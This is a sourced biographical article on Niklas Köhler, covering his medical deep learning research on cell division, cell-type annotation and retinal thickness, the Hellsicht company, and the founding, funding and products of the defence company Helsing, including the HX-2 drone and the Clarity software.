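# Niklas Köhler: from medical AI research to co-founding Helsing

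## Medical image research at Helmholtz Munich, 2017 to 2020

Niklas Köhler is a German machine learning researcher who founded Helsing, a defence technology company in Munich, with Torsten Reil and Gundbert Scherf in 2021. Köhler is its president and chief product officer, and Reil and Scherf are its co-chief executives. According to the Copenhagen Democracy Summit's 2026 speaker profile *Gundbert Scherf*, Helsing's products include strike drones that destroy targets by flying into them, unmanned combat aircraft, underwater gliders and software platforms, and Ukraine uses its technology operationally.

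Before co-founding Helsing, Köhler did research at Helmholtz Munich, the German research centre for environmental health, then called Helmholtz Zentrum München. His work there, which was unrelated to defence, includes a 2017 paper on recognising the stages of cell division, a 2019 preprint on naming cell types and a 2020 paper on diabetic eye disease. All of it relies on a few ideas from machine learning.

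### Neural networks, training and classification

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "healthy" or "severe". A neural network does this by passing the image's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of class k is exp(z_k), where z_k is the score of that class, divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

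The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program gives the network an example that an expert has labeled with the right answer. It measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives an error of 2.30. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over thousands of examples. Researchers test the finished network on examples held back from training, since a large network can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones.

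Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers to learn useful features from raw data. In older methods, a person chose what to measure, such as a cell's area and roundness, and a simpler algorithm worked with the measurements. Deep learning removes the need to choose measurements by hand, but it usually needs many labelled examples, and in medicine labelling takes doctors' time.

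### Linking the papers to the founder

The best evidence that the researcher and Helsing's co-founder are the same person is a disclosure in the preprint of the eye study, *Self-supervised retinal thickness prediction enables deep learning from unlabeled data* (Holmberg, Köhler and colleagues, 2019): "N.D.K reports ownership interest in Hellsicht GmbH". Köhler founded Hellsicht, a Munich deep learning company, in 2017, and it became part of Helsing. The middle initial also matches the financial data site Zonebourse, which lists a Niklas Darius Köhler as founder of both companies. *Reconstructing cell cycle and disease progression using deep learning* (Eulenberg, Köhler and colleagues, 2017) omits the initial, but it comes from the same institute and shares a co-author with the eye study, Fabian Theis, who led the eye study as director of Helmholtz Munich's Institute of Computational Biology.

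No degree record or thesis under Köhler's name has come to light. The law firm POELLATH, which advised an investor in Helsing's €450 million financing round, calls Köhler a physicist in a note that misspells the name as "Niklas Höhler". The physics department of LMU Munich is among the institutions behind the 2017 paper, which is consistent with a background in physics but doesn't establish one. The eye study lists Köhler under two affiliations, Helmholtz and the School of Life Sciences Weihenstephan at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Doctoral students often have a double affiliation, but so do other researchers.

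### The 2017 paper: cell division in the right order

An imaging flow cytometer photographs cells one by one as they flow past a camera. Eulenberg and colleagues took 32,266 such images of Jurkat cells, a line of human immune cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, and trained a network to recognise seven stages of the cell cycle. The cell grows and copies its DNA during G1, S and G2, together called interphase, and divides during prophase, metaphase, anaphase and telophase.

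The labels came from two fluorescent stains, one for DNA and one for a protein that marks dividing cells. The network received only the brightfield and darkfield channels, which need no stain. Avoiding stains is useful because they can disturb the process under study, and for many processes nobody knows a suitable one. According to the paper, a little fluorescence may leak into the unstained channels, so the separation may not have been perfect.

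Their network, DeepFlow, adapts a widely used design called Inception to small images. It has 42 layers: thirteen modules of three layers each, then a convolution layer (which passes small filters across the image), a fully connected layer and the softmax classifier. Before classifying each image, DeepFlow reduces it to 336 numbers. The paper's main result concerns how cells line up in the space of those numbers.

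The final classifier can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so training pushes images of different stages apart, while images that look alike stay close together. The researchers plotted the result with t-SNE, a method that draws points from a high-dimensional space in two or three dimensions and tries to keep neighbours together. The cells formed a long cylinder with the stages in chronological order, even though the stages had entered training as unrelated categories. The amount of DNA in each cell, which the researchers read from a fluorescence channel that was not part of the network's input, also correlated with position along the cylinder, so the order held within interphase and not just between the named stages. The plot does not confirm the order for the whole cycle, because there were too few cells in anaphase and telophase to be visible.

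The stages fall into order because neighbouring stages look more alike than distant ones, and a network that sorts by appearance tends to put similar images near each other. Eulenberg and colleagues state that the reconstruction fails where neighbouring stages lack this similarity. They also tried the method on 30,000 photographs of the retina in four grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The grades again fell into order of severity for the 8,000 images in the validation set.

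In the cell images, the method also found a group nobody had labelled, a small cluster separate from the cylinder. It contained cells from all three interphase stages, with broken walls and outgrowths. These were dead cells that the software filter had failed to remove.

The paper also reports that DeepFlow processed about 1,000 cells a second on a single graphics processor. Older techniques managed roughly 10, because they first had to outline and measure each cell. At DeepFlow's speed, a cytometer could in principle physically sort cells as they passed through, which the instruments of the time could not do. The researchers suggested this as a possibility but did not build such a sorter.

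DeepFlow's headline accuracy figure needs careful interpretation because 97.78% of the cells were in interphase. With the three interphase stages merged into one class, DeepFlow classified 98.73% of cells correctly. An earlier method had reached 92.35% on the same data by boosting, which combines many weak classifiers, in this case using measured features. The error rate therefore fell from 7.65% to 1.27%, the "sixfold" reduction reported in the abstract. A program that labelled every cell "interphase" would have easily beaten the earlier method and come within a percentage point of DeepFlow.

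| Method | Accuracy | Error | Wrong answers among 32,266 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosting on measured features | 92.35% | 7.65% | about 2,470 |
| Always answering "interphase" | 97.78% | 2.22% | about 720 |
| DeepFlow | 98.73% | 1.27% | about 410 |

The program in the middle row would be useless because it would miss every dividing cell. A confusion matrix reveals this failure, which accuracy hides. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and every other entry counts one kind of mistake. Boosting made no mistakes on cells in anaphase or telophase, but it assigned many interphase cells to the dividing stages. A biologist who collected the cells it labeled "dividing" would have got many that were not. DeepFlow's almost diagonal matrix is a better argument for the network than the factor of six, because it shows that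 DeepFlow found most of the dividing cells and raised few false alarms.

Accuracy fell to 79.40% when the network classified all seven stages separately. Dividing cells make up only 2.22% of the data, so more than 18 of the 20.6 percentage points of error came from interphase cells. The interphase stages, G1, S and G2, are also hard to tell apart by eye.

All these figures come from fivefold cross-validation, in which the researchers split one dataset into five parts, trained the network on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was tested once. A January 2026 review, *Applications of AI to single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, warns that splitting a single dataset this way makes good results more likely. The warning concerns classifiers of gene activity, but it applies equally to a network trained and tested on one cell line in one set of recordings.

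### The 2019 preprint: a task where deep learning did not win

Köhler next worked with tables of numbers instead of images. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts each gene's messenger molecules in individual cells. Biologists use these counts to identify each cell's type, and since this is slow by hand, many groups have written classifiers for it. In 2019 Köhler, Büttner, Andriamanga and Theis released the preprint *Deep learning does not outperform classical machine learning for cell-type annotation*. A later group around Theis wrote that the networks were multi-layer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, and that they failed to beat linear models within single tissues. A linear model multiplies each gene's value by one weight per class and adds up the results, with no layers in between.

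Abdelaal and colleagues (2019) independently compared 22 classifiers on 27 datasets and recommended a support vector machine, a general-purpose method that separates classes with flat boundaries. Two deep learning tools, ACTINN and scVI, scored lower overall, which the team described as "supporting recent observations by Köhler et al." They also advised designers of specialised classifiers to avoid adding complexity that brings no benefit.

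A 2024 paper by Fischer, Fischer and colleagues, again including Theis, limited this finding. *scTab* trained classifiers on 22.2 million cells of 164 types from across the human body and scored them with the macro F1-score. For each cell type, F1 combines precision (the share of cells given that label that are of that type) with recall (the share of cells of that type that the classifier finds). The macro score averages over types, so rare ones count as much as common ones. On the five classes of the 2017 paper, the program that always answers "interphase" would score about 0.20. In the 2024 paper, the best linear model scored 0.785, a multi-layer perceptron 0.797 and the paper's own network, scTab, 0.830. Much of scTab's advantage came from distinguishing closely related subtypes. The paper explicitly contrasts this with the 2019 result and attributes the change to the scale of the data.

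Pre-trained models have done less well. Souza and Mehta (2026), in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, compared foundation models with a short pipeline that ranks the genes in each cell, compresses the result and applies a linear classifier. The foundation models were large networks that other groups had trained on unlabelled cell data for general use. The pipeline matched or came close to the best known scores on several benchmarks, and did better than the foundation models on cell types and organisms absent from the training data. This is compatible with the scTab result. Souza and Mehta used the foundation models as released, with only a linear classifier on top. Fischer and colleagues tried one such model in the same way and also found it worse than their linear baseline (0.730). The network that beat the linear models in 2024 was trained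 directly on millions of labelled cells. For smaller collections, the 2019 conclusion still looks sound.

### The 2020 paper: retinal thickness as a free teacher

The eye study, *Self-supervised retinal thickness prediction enables deep learning from unlabelled data* (Holmberg, Köhler and colleagues, 2020), addressed the shortage of labels directly. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2020, but the details and figures here come from the December 2019 preprint. Its statement of contributions is the clearest record of what Köhler did in any of this research. Köhler and Theis conceived the study and supervised it with Karsten Kortuem of the LMU eye hospital in Munich, while Olle Holmberg developed the models and the data analysis.

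On the preprint's title page, a # follows the names of Holmberg and Köhler. Journals often use such a mark for authors who contributed equally. The page has a note for the asterisk, which marks the corresponding authors, but none for the #, so equal first authorship is plausible but unconfirmed. Helmholtz Munich's press release on the study, *I Can See It in Your Eyes*, calls Holmberg the first author.

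Doctors can examine the retina with a fundus photograph, a flat picture of the back of the eye that is cheap and can be taken with a smartphone. They can also use optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses infrared light to make cross-sections of the tissue, and measure the retina's thickness at every point. Doctors can learn a good deal about diabetic eye disease from this thickness, but many eye care centres have no OCT device. The LMU eye hospital had a large archive in which each OCT scan came with an infrared fundus photograph of the same eye.

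Holmberg and colleagues used the archive for self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a task whose answers come from the data itself, so no expert has to label the examples. Their network learned to predict the thickness map from the flat photograph. The usual alternative is to start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. The team argued that such networks are much larger than medical tasks require, and that features learned from everyday pictures transfer poorly to small and subtle signs of disease.

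To make the thickness maps, the researchers first needed a network that could outline the retina in an OCT image. This network did require labels: 1,009 hand-marked images for training and validation, which took one clinician less than a week. On the test images, its outlines had a mean overlap of 0.94 with the hand-drawn ones, measured as the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The network then processed 121,985 scans from 20,995 patients. After removing faulty and poor recordings, the researchers had 96,824 pairs of photograph and thickness map.

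In the second stage, a network called DeepRT learned to predict the map from the photograph. On 17,969 scans held back for testing, it was off by 33 micrometres on average, less than 10% of the true thickness. It did worse where the retina was swollen. For maps with readings of 400 micrometres or more, the average error was 50 to 61 micrometres, or 13% to 15%. Three retinal specialists then judged real and predicted maps of 261 patients without knowing which maps belonged together. Where there was thickening, they reached the same verdict on the real and the predicted map in 79% of cases. Agreement among the specialists was 89%, so some information was lost in the prediction. Seeing a predicted map helped them spot atrophy, a thinning of the retina, but not swelling, which they could already recognise in the photograph.

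In the third stage, the researchers took the part of DeepRT that processes the photograph, with its trained weights, and trained it further to sort colour fundus photographs into five grades of diabetic retinopathy. The images came from a public competition and from different patients, with about 35,100 for training and 10,906 for testing. For comparison, they trained the same small network from random weights, and also ResNet50, a standard network already trained on ImageNet. They repeated this with 25%, 10%, 5% and 3% of the training images.

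The DeepRT start did better than both alternatives, especially on the small subsets. With 8,781 labelled photographs, it matched the accuracy of the random start with all 35,124, using 26,343 fewer labels. The paper's discussion section is slightly more cautious, saying that it "nearly recovered" the full accuracy. The reduction is relative to an untrained copy of the same network, not to the best method then available, and it doesn't count the 1,009 marked OCT images that DeepRT required. ResNet50 was a harder comparison, and there DeepRT also had the advantage of being smaller, with about 125,000 weights to ResNet50's 23 million.

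In the preprint, doctors judged thickness maps, while the network that grades retinopathy was compared only with other networks. The press release goes further, equating the method's diagnostic performance with that of human experts and quoting Theis, who called it "ready for immediate use in clinics". Holmberg and colleagues also note as a limitation that someone has to find a suitable training task for each disease, which takes close work between doctors and engineers. They had tried only one such task.

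Theis's group later studied the same question for gene activity. Richter, Bahrami and colleagues write in *Delineating the effective use of self-supervised learning in single-cell genomics* that identifying where self-supervision beats traditional methods "remains a nuanced challenge".

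## From Hellsicht to the founding of Helsing

During his research years, Köhler also had a small company called Hellsicht (German for "clairvoyance"). According to its entry in a local startup directory, Munich Startup's *HELLSICHT GmbH* (2017), it advised clients and built custom deep learning systems for industry and research. Its work ranged from inspection systems for factory quality control to the analysis of complex medical data. The entry lists three employees and does not mention defence.

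### Hellsicht in the records

Munich Startup gives 2016 as Hellsicht's founding year. The startup news site Sifted reports that Köhler founded the company in 2017 and that Helsing later absorbed it. Both years could be right, because a German limited company (GmbH) legally exists only once a court has entered it in the commercial register, and founders often start work before that.

The register numbers suggest that Helsing Germany GmbH was entered in the Munich register in early 2017, although Helsing itself dates only from 2021. Helsing Germany, whose 2022 accounts Köhler signed (*Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2022 bis zum 31.12.2022*, 2024), has the number HRB 229885. The main company, Helsing GmbH, has the much higher number 264368 in a business database (Implisense, *Helsing GmbH*). Munich's numbers rise over time, and an unrelated firm received number 247947 in April 2019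 (*BIG Vision Leadership GmbH*), so Helsing Germany's entry must be older than that. Between April 2019 and March 2021 the numbers rose by about 700 a month. At that pace, number 229885 would date from about February 2017, the month in which Hellsicht's directory entry was last updated.

Helsing Germany is therefore probably Hellsicht under a new name. This is an inference, because the name Hellsicht does not appear in the accounts. At the end of 2021 the company owed its shareholders €1.58 million, and its debts exceeded its assets by €1.21 million, so its owners were largely funding it. Köhler remained its managing director until August 2025, according to Helsing Germany's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024*.

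The trade mark records are harder to reconcile with the renaming. IP Australia's *Trade mark 2510006* lists Hellsicht GmbH as the owner of the word "Helsing". The filing dates from December 2024, eight months after Köhler signed accounts under the name Helsing Germany. But it extends an international registration due for renewal in September 2031. Such registrations last ten years, so this one dates from 2021 and may simply still carry an old company name. The goods it covers include missiles, bombs and radar jammers. TrademarkDir's *Hellsicht GmbH*, a listing of American filings, gives the company's address as Sendlinger Straße 2 in Munich, which was also Helsing's first registered address. Even if the renaming is wrong, the two companies were clearly connected.

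Some directory entries are mistaken. Zonebourse names Reil, Scherf and Köhler as joint founders of Hellsicht and describes it as a defence company. But Scherf told the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, in *Combat AI from Europe*, that the founders first met in 2020, several years after Hellsicht began. Zonebourse has probably attributed Helsing's history to the older firm. Munich Startup also lists an investment in Hellsicht in May 2021, without an investor or an amount. Helsing raised its first outside money that spring, so this entry may also confuse the two companies.

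The current version of Munich Startup's *HELLSICHT GmbH* gives an impossible founding year, 2026. The site lists the same year for other, older companies, so the error is in the directory. A separate Hellsicht GmbH was in fact founded in Gießen in 2026, but it has a different managing director and offers IT consulting, according to Implisense's *Hellsicht GmbH*.

### From tumours to drones

Köhler explained the change of direction to *Wired* in July 2023, saying that people from the defence sector had approached him and that finding drones turned out to resemble finding cancer in CT scans (cross-sectional X-ray images of the body). Before they approached him, he had been sceptical about defence. His published research concerned cells, gene activity and retinas, so the CT example may come from Hellsicht's medical work or just be an easy illustration.

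The comparison describes the basic task well. A tumour in a scan and a distant drone in a video frame may each fill a few dozen pixels. Both are also rare, which creates the same statistical problem. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images contain the object, and a detector finds 95% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty images. It will produce 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about nine alarms in ten will be wrong. Anyone who has built a detector for rare disease has met this problem, and the methods for dealing with it carry over to drones.

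But an enemy, unlike a tumour, learns what the detector looks for and counters it with camouflage, decoys and jamming. Helsing's own trade mark covers "military decoys in the nature of unmanned aerial vehicles", which are meant to fool systems of this kind. A detector that did well on last month's recordings may fail because its success gave the enemy a reason to adapt.

Conditions also change faster in war. Hospitals replace scanners and treat different kinds of patients, and medical networks often get worse when they move from one hospital to another, but these changes usually happen over years. Simon Brünjes, who is responsible for Helsing's drone operations in Ukraine, told Ukrinform that battlefield conditions there change about every two weeks, referring mainly to radio signals and jamming. A company working there needs to collect new data and retrain its networks quickly, which may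 matter more than how accurate the first version was. Checking the networks' answers is also harder in war, because an army often cannot inspect what it has hit, whereas a hospital can confirm a suspected tumour with a tissue sample.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Let M be the harm from missing a real target and F the harm from acting on a false one. If the detector gives a probability p that the target is real, acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means p is greater than F / (F + M). In cancer screening, acting usually means ordering another test. If missing a cancer is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold is 1%, so doctors should follow up even faint suspicions. If acting means firing a weapon, and a mistaken strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 90%.

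These ratios are illustrative and depend on the task. An air defence crew that misses an attacking drone may die, so a low threshold for a warning makes sense. Strikes on the ground are different. According to Resilience Media's *How Helsing Sees the World* (2025), Brünjes described seeing targets near the front that were close to Ukrainian kindergartens and civilian traffic, and gave this as a reason for having a person make the decision.

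A doctor who reviews a network's suggestions does a similar job, but usually has more time and can ask for a second scan. Helsing acknowledges on its website that a person's ability to scrutinise an AI system depends on tiredness, mental workload, the design of the display and how reliable the system seems. Köhler's comparison explains why someone with his training could be useful to a defence company, but it is a poor guide to how safely the resulting systems will work, because the hardest parts of the military problem don't arise when analysing a scan.

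### Three founders

Scherf's remark about 2020 is the only known account of the founders' first meeting, and he did not say who introduced them. Scherf was working with the defence industry at the time, so he may have been among the people who approached Köhler, but this is a guess.

The three had very different backgrounds. Reil, a biologist by training, left a doctorate at Oxford in 2001 to start NaturalMotion, which made software for simulating movement in games and films. The game developer Zynga bought it for $527 million in 2014, according to a company analysis by Contrary Research. Reil therefore knew how to build and sell a technology company. He also had long experience with simulation, which is useful for training AI systems on situations too dangerous or expensive to stage.

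Scherf had been a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, responsible for aerospace and defence. He had also spent two years as an adviser at the German defence ministry under Ursula von der Leyen. Contrary Research credits him with organising the creation of the military's first information domain service while he was there. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, an early Helsing investor, told Sifted that this experience mattered because a company selling to the German armed forces has to convince the military and then win approval in parliament, and Scherf understood both steps.

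Köhler brought the machine learning expertise to Helsing, having published research and sold AI systems through Hellsicht. Hellsicht developed a new solution for each client, whereas Helsing's purpose, as listed in Implisense, is to develop and sell products, with consulting and project work to support them. A product is expensive to develop but can be sold many times, which makes it more attractive to investors than consulting.

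Helsing's articles of association date from 27 January 2021. Zawya's *HELSING GMBH* gives 17 March 2021 as the date of incorporation, probably the day the company was entered in the register. Köhler later told Ukrinform that the company at first concentrated on adding software to existing equipment such as artillery and helicopters.

### The case for a defence company, and the pledge

Reil traces the idea to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. He told *Wired*, in an interview quoted by Sifted, that in the following years he worried about "falling behind the key technologies in our open societies". Scherf told Ukrinform that the founders already believed in 2020 that Europe's democracies were under attack. This view became much more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when Helsing was less than a year old.

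The founders also point to a 2018 protest at Google. Thousands of employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to find objects in drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. The work was close to the task Köhler compared with reading CT scans. The protesters believed a technology company should stay out of war, but Helsing argues on its website that open societies that care about ethics cannot leave advanced defence technology to others, and that elected governments should control the ethical decisions it involves.

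This argument is strongest against the view that people with scruples should refuse to take part. If they all refused, armies would still buy AI, and people with fewer scruples would build it. The argument is weaker as a defence of any particular weapon, since a company could use it to justify almost anything a rival state might also develop. Whether a weapon is defensible then depends largely on who the customers are.

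Helsing has pledged to sell only to democracies. The pledge leaves open which states count, who decides, and what happens to equipment already delivered when a customer stops qualifying. In 2022 the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index classed Ukraine, Helsing's best-known customer, as a "hybrid regime", a category between democracy and authoritarian rule. Most Europeans would still consider Ukraine a legitimate customer, which suggests that the pledge rests more on political judgement than on a fixed test. The pledge also covers only Helsing's own customers, so it does not settle where partner companies may export a shared product. Helsing later developed software for the Eurofighter, which its manufacturers have also sold to Saudi Arabia.

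### The first money and the protest

Helsing raised €8.5 million in seed capital in spring 2021, according to Raue (2022), a law firm that advised its next investor. Reil told Resilience Media that the founders raised this first round from European investors to keep the company under European control.

A much larger round followed in November. Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek, invested €100 million of the €102.5 million total, and existing British, French and German shareholders provided the rest. Ek joined the three founders on the advisory board, according to Helsing's lawyers at YPOG (2021). Silicon Canals reported that the company had a team of more than 70 by then.

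The Financial Times put Helsing's value at just over €400 million, a figure repeated in Mixmag Asia's *Artists criticise Spotify CEO's €100 million investment in AI defence tech*. The investors bought about a quarter of the company if that figure included the new money, or about a fifth if it did not. The register fits the lower share better. On 21 October 2021 the shareholders voted to create new shares with a face value of €7,500, just under 18% of the enlarged capital. The timing suggests that these shares were for the new round.

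Ek announced the investment on Twitter on 9 November, and musicians and listeners soon called for people to cancel their Spotify subscriptions. MusicTech's *Artists boycott Spotify as CEO invests €100m in AI defense tech* quotes one objection, that funding weapons technology was a "complete contradiction" of what music stands for. In a press statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*, Ek defended the investment as part of Prima Materia's aim of using ambitious science and technology to solve the world's biggest problems.

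The protest returned on a larger scale in 2025, when Prima Materia led another funding round. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported that the band Deerhoof removed its music from Spotify that June, and that King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and others followed. Some of the campaign relied on false claims linking Helsing to Israel. The European Broadcasting Union examined these claims in EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott*. The musicians targeted Ek, whose fortune came largely from their industry, and Köhler played little part in the dispute.

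### Design AI

In 2022 Helsing took over Design AI, another small Munich company that built custom AI systems. Its founders, Frederik Mattwich and Keesiu Wong, had met as students at the Technical University of Munich. Their post on Helsing's blog, *How we got into defence tech and why we're joining Helsing*, describes a profitable firm of about 20 people with clients in media, retail, construction and other industries.

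Design AI already worked on defence, unlike Hellsicht as described in its 2017 profile. It had developed a system for analysing video and a way to plan routes with graph neural networks, which process data arranged as points and connections, such as a road map. To help people plan military missions, it had also used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The company won the European Defence Agency's innovation prize in 2021.

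Mattwich and Wong write that defence had fascinated them more than any of their other projects. They liked the technical challenge of making military software safe, robust and understandable to its users, and they wanted democracies to lead in a technology that armies around the world were already adopting. They also cite Helsing's commitment to European ethical standards and NATO's principles for the use of AI. The post ends with a link to Helsing's job advertisements, so it was meant partly to recruit. The takeover gave Helsing experience in reinforcement learning and mission planning, neither of which features in Köhler's published research.

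## President and chief product officer of Helsing

By July 2023, when *Wired* interviewed him, Köhler was Helsing's chief product officer, the executive responsible for what a company builds and in what order. By December 2024 he was president and chief product officer, according to Sifted, which took its list of executives from Helsing's website. It is unclear what the presidency added to the job. That month, heise online's *Swarm formation* called him co-head of technology, probably by mistake, since Helsing already had a chief technology officer, Robert Fink, formerly of the American data analysis company Palantir.

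Köhler is also a managing director, an office whose holder can sign contracts for a German company and is legally responsible for its conduct. Helsing's October 2023 entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), lists all three founders as managing directors. The June 2026 entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), covers Helsing SE, a European public company at the same address, and lists only Scherf and Köhler. A month later, Helsing (2026) announced that its board was unchanged and still included the founders. Neither 2026 document gives Köhler's executive title, but no report of a change has come to light.

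Köhler also managed Helsing Germany, the subsidiary that probably began as Hellsicht. At the end of 2024 it had liabilities of €136.8 million, up from €9.1 million a year earlier, and almost half of this was customers' advance payments. It had an average of 30 employees and carried forward a loss of €49.3 million. The accounts do not list the customers or the goods, but the timing fits the first large drone orders for Ukraine.

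Köhler is one of Helsing's largest shareholders. Sifted examined a shareholder list from late January 2025 and found that he held 14.55% through a personal company, Niklas Köhler UG. Ek's fund Prima Materia had the largest stake, 16.83%. Scherf's company held 14.68% and Reil's held 14.37%. Reil also held shares in his own name, and the founders together owned more than 43%.

Later funding rounds will have reduced these stakes. Helsing raised €600 million at a valuation of €12 billion in June 2025 (Sraders, 2025, *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia*). It raised another $1.8 billion at $18 billion in July 2026. If both valuations include the new money, the buyers of new shares received 5% and then 10% of the company. A founder who neither bought nor sold would keep 0.95 × 0.90 of the earlier stake, which would leave Köhler with about 12.4% of Helsing. The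 true figure may differ, because founders sometimes sell shares in such rounds and companies often issue shares to their staff. Helsing's workforce grew from about 350 in December 2024 to more than 900 in September 2025, according to a company fact sheet (Helsing, 2025).

### Software for the battlefield and the Eurofighter

In 2023 Helsing made only software. Its main system merged data from cameras, radar and other sensors into one picture of the battlefield, which Köhler described to *Wired* as a replacement for phone calls and hand-drawn maps.

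Helsing has not published its method, but a textbook example shows what such software can add. Suppose a drone's camera locates a vehicle with a typical error of 20 metres, and a radar detects one 60 metres from that position with a typical error of 50 metres. The typical error in the distance between them is the square root of 20² + 50², or about 54 metres, so the two sightings could easily be of the same vehicle. Someone marking both on a paper map might count two. A program that merges them would weight each position by one divided by its squared error, giving the camera 86% of the weight and the merged position a typical error of about 19 metres.

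Helsing also moved into electronic warfare, the detection, jamming and protection of radio and radar signals in combat. In June 2023 the German defence ministry selected Helsing and the German branch of the Swedish manufacturer Saab to upgrade 15 Eurofighter jets for missions against enemy air defences, according to Helsing (2023). On these missions the aircraft has to recognise radars from their signals. A conventional system compares each signal with a library of known radars, and can fail when an enemy changes a radar's signal pattern. A trained neural network can still group an unfamiliar signal with the ones it most resembles.

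The contract followed more than two years later. When Helsing (2025) announced it in November 2025, the company said only that it was worth at least €100 million but less than €1 billion. Helsing and Saab then had three years to integrate Helsing's software, Cirra, into Saab's sensor equipment on the aircraft.

### The HX-2 strike drone

Helsing unveiled its HX-2 drone on 2 December 2024 (Helsing, 2024). The company's software already ran on the HF-1, a plywood-bodied strike drone that Ukrainian companies built, but the HX-2 made Helsing a drone manufacturer itself. According to heise online, the HX-2 weighs up to 12 kilograms, carries up to 4.5 kilograms of explosive, and has a range of 100 kilometres and a top speed of 250 kilometres an hour. Flying its full range takes at least 24 minutes, which gives an enemy plenty of time to jam its radio link or satellite navigation, so the HX-2 navigates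 with stored maps.

Köhler seldom appears in Helsing's announcements. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing further strengthens European defence capabilities with funding round* quotes a joint statement by him and the other founders on the July 2024 round. He made his own statement about the HX-2, which he describes in NextGen Defense's *HX-2 strike drone* as combining "mass, autonomy and precision". He also suggests that large numbers of the drones along a border could act as a shield against invasion.

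He later told journalists that the HX-2 had been tested successfully in several countries by those countries' own soldiers, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*. He credited the results to the way Helsing develops, tests and trains the drone. He would not discuss trials with the German armed forces, or with the British army in Kenya, that had been in the news. The HX-2 is the product most closely associated with Köhler, though his speaking for it doesn't show that he designed it.

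The border shield would require a very large number of drones. At Helsing's press day in July 2025, its staff told journalists that the German army might use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia, according to Resilience Media. Sixty days at that rate would take 120,000, and the army would need 200,000 in storage if Russia destroyed 40% of the stocks at the start. Helsing sells drones and so benefits from high estimates, but these give a sense of the scale required. According to the investor research site Sacra, Helsing was delivering "several hundred" HX-2s a month to Ukraine in January 2026, less than one day's supply at the wartime rate of 2,000 a day.

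### Centaur, the CA-1 Europa and Clarity

Other executives have represented Helsing's work on combat aircraft. Centaur, an AI pilot, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. When Helsing announced the flights, it quoted Antoine Bordes, then its vice president for AI. In *Helsing unveils Area 9 research division and launches RX-1 robotics platform*, Chomsky attributes Centaur to Area 9, the research division Bordes leads.

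Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning in simulated air combat. Stephanie Lingemann, who leads Helsing's air division, told journalists at the press day that an AI pilot could collect a million flight hours in 72 hours, while experienced human pilots retire with about 5,000. This is nearly 14,000 simulated hours for each real one, so the training must run many fights at once, faster than real time, or both. These hours can't be compared directly with a human pilot's, because a program learning by trial and error needs far more practice than a person, and a simulated radar or missile may behave differently from a real one. The Gripen flights showed that Centaur could control a real fighter, but not that it was better than the human pilot it flew against.

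Helsing also intends Centaur to fly the CA-1 Europa, an unmanned combat aircraft. In September 2025 the company showed a full-size design study of the CA-1 and said it expected the production version to be operational within four years.

In November 2026, Helsing launched Clarity, returning to the kind of software Köhler had described in 2023. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that Clarity combines sensor data, written reports and public sources. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks in several steps, search this material for military equipment and positions. When an operator selects a target, Clarity prepares the information a weapon needs.

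Clarity runs on the customer's own servers. Bloomberg's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026) presents it as an option for European governments that are uneasy about relying on American software. Helsing did not disclose whether any armed force was using Clarity. Linnemann's *Clarity* (2026) quotes two executives, Scherf and Fink, but not Köhler.

According to Helsing, Clarity proposes a target only when independent sources agree. This can greatly reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, the detector for rare objects gave 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If a second, equally good detector had to confirm each alarm, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain. But a good decoy may fool both detectors, so their mistakes would not be independent.

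### The shared-technology argument

At the press day in July 2025, journalists asked whether a company working on land, in the air and at sea lacked focus. Köhler replied that there was "huge overlap in the technology foundation". He said Helsing's products store data, send it across a network and control vehicles in similar ways, whether the vehicle flies, drives or swims.

His example was the inference engine, the software that runs a neural network after training. It loads the network's weights, takes in sensor data and does the calculations on the available chip. Köhler said the engine in the Eurofighter electronic warfare programme was the same one Helsing runs on a small drone.

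This is plausible because a network does much the same arithmetic on a radar signal as on a video frame. Both the jet and the drone also have to work with limited computing power and unreliable connections. With a shared engine, an improvement for one product can benefit the others, but an undetected fault can also spread to them.

How much money this saves depends on how much of the work the products share. Suppose each product would cost 100 to build separately, so five companies with one product each would spend 500. If the shared foundation accounts for 60 of that 100, one company building all five would spend 60 + 5 × 40 = 260, a saving of 48%. If the foundation accounts for only 20, the company would spend 20 + 5 × 80 = 420, a saving of 16%. Köhler gave no figures that would show which case is closer to Helsing's.

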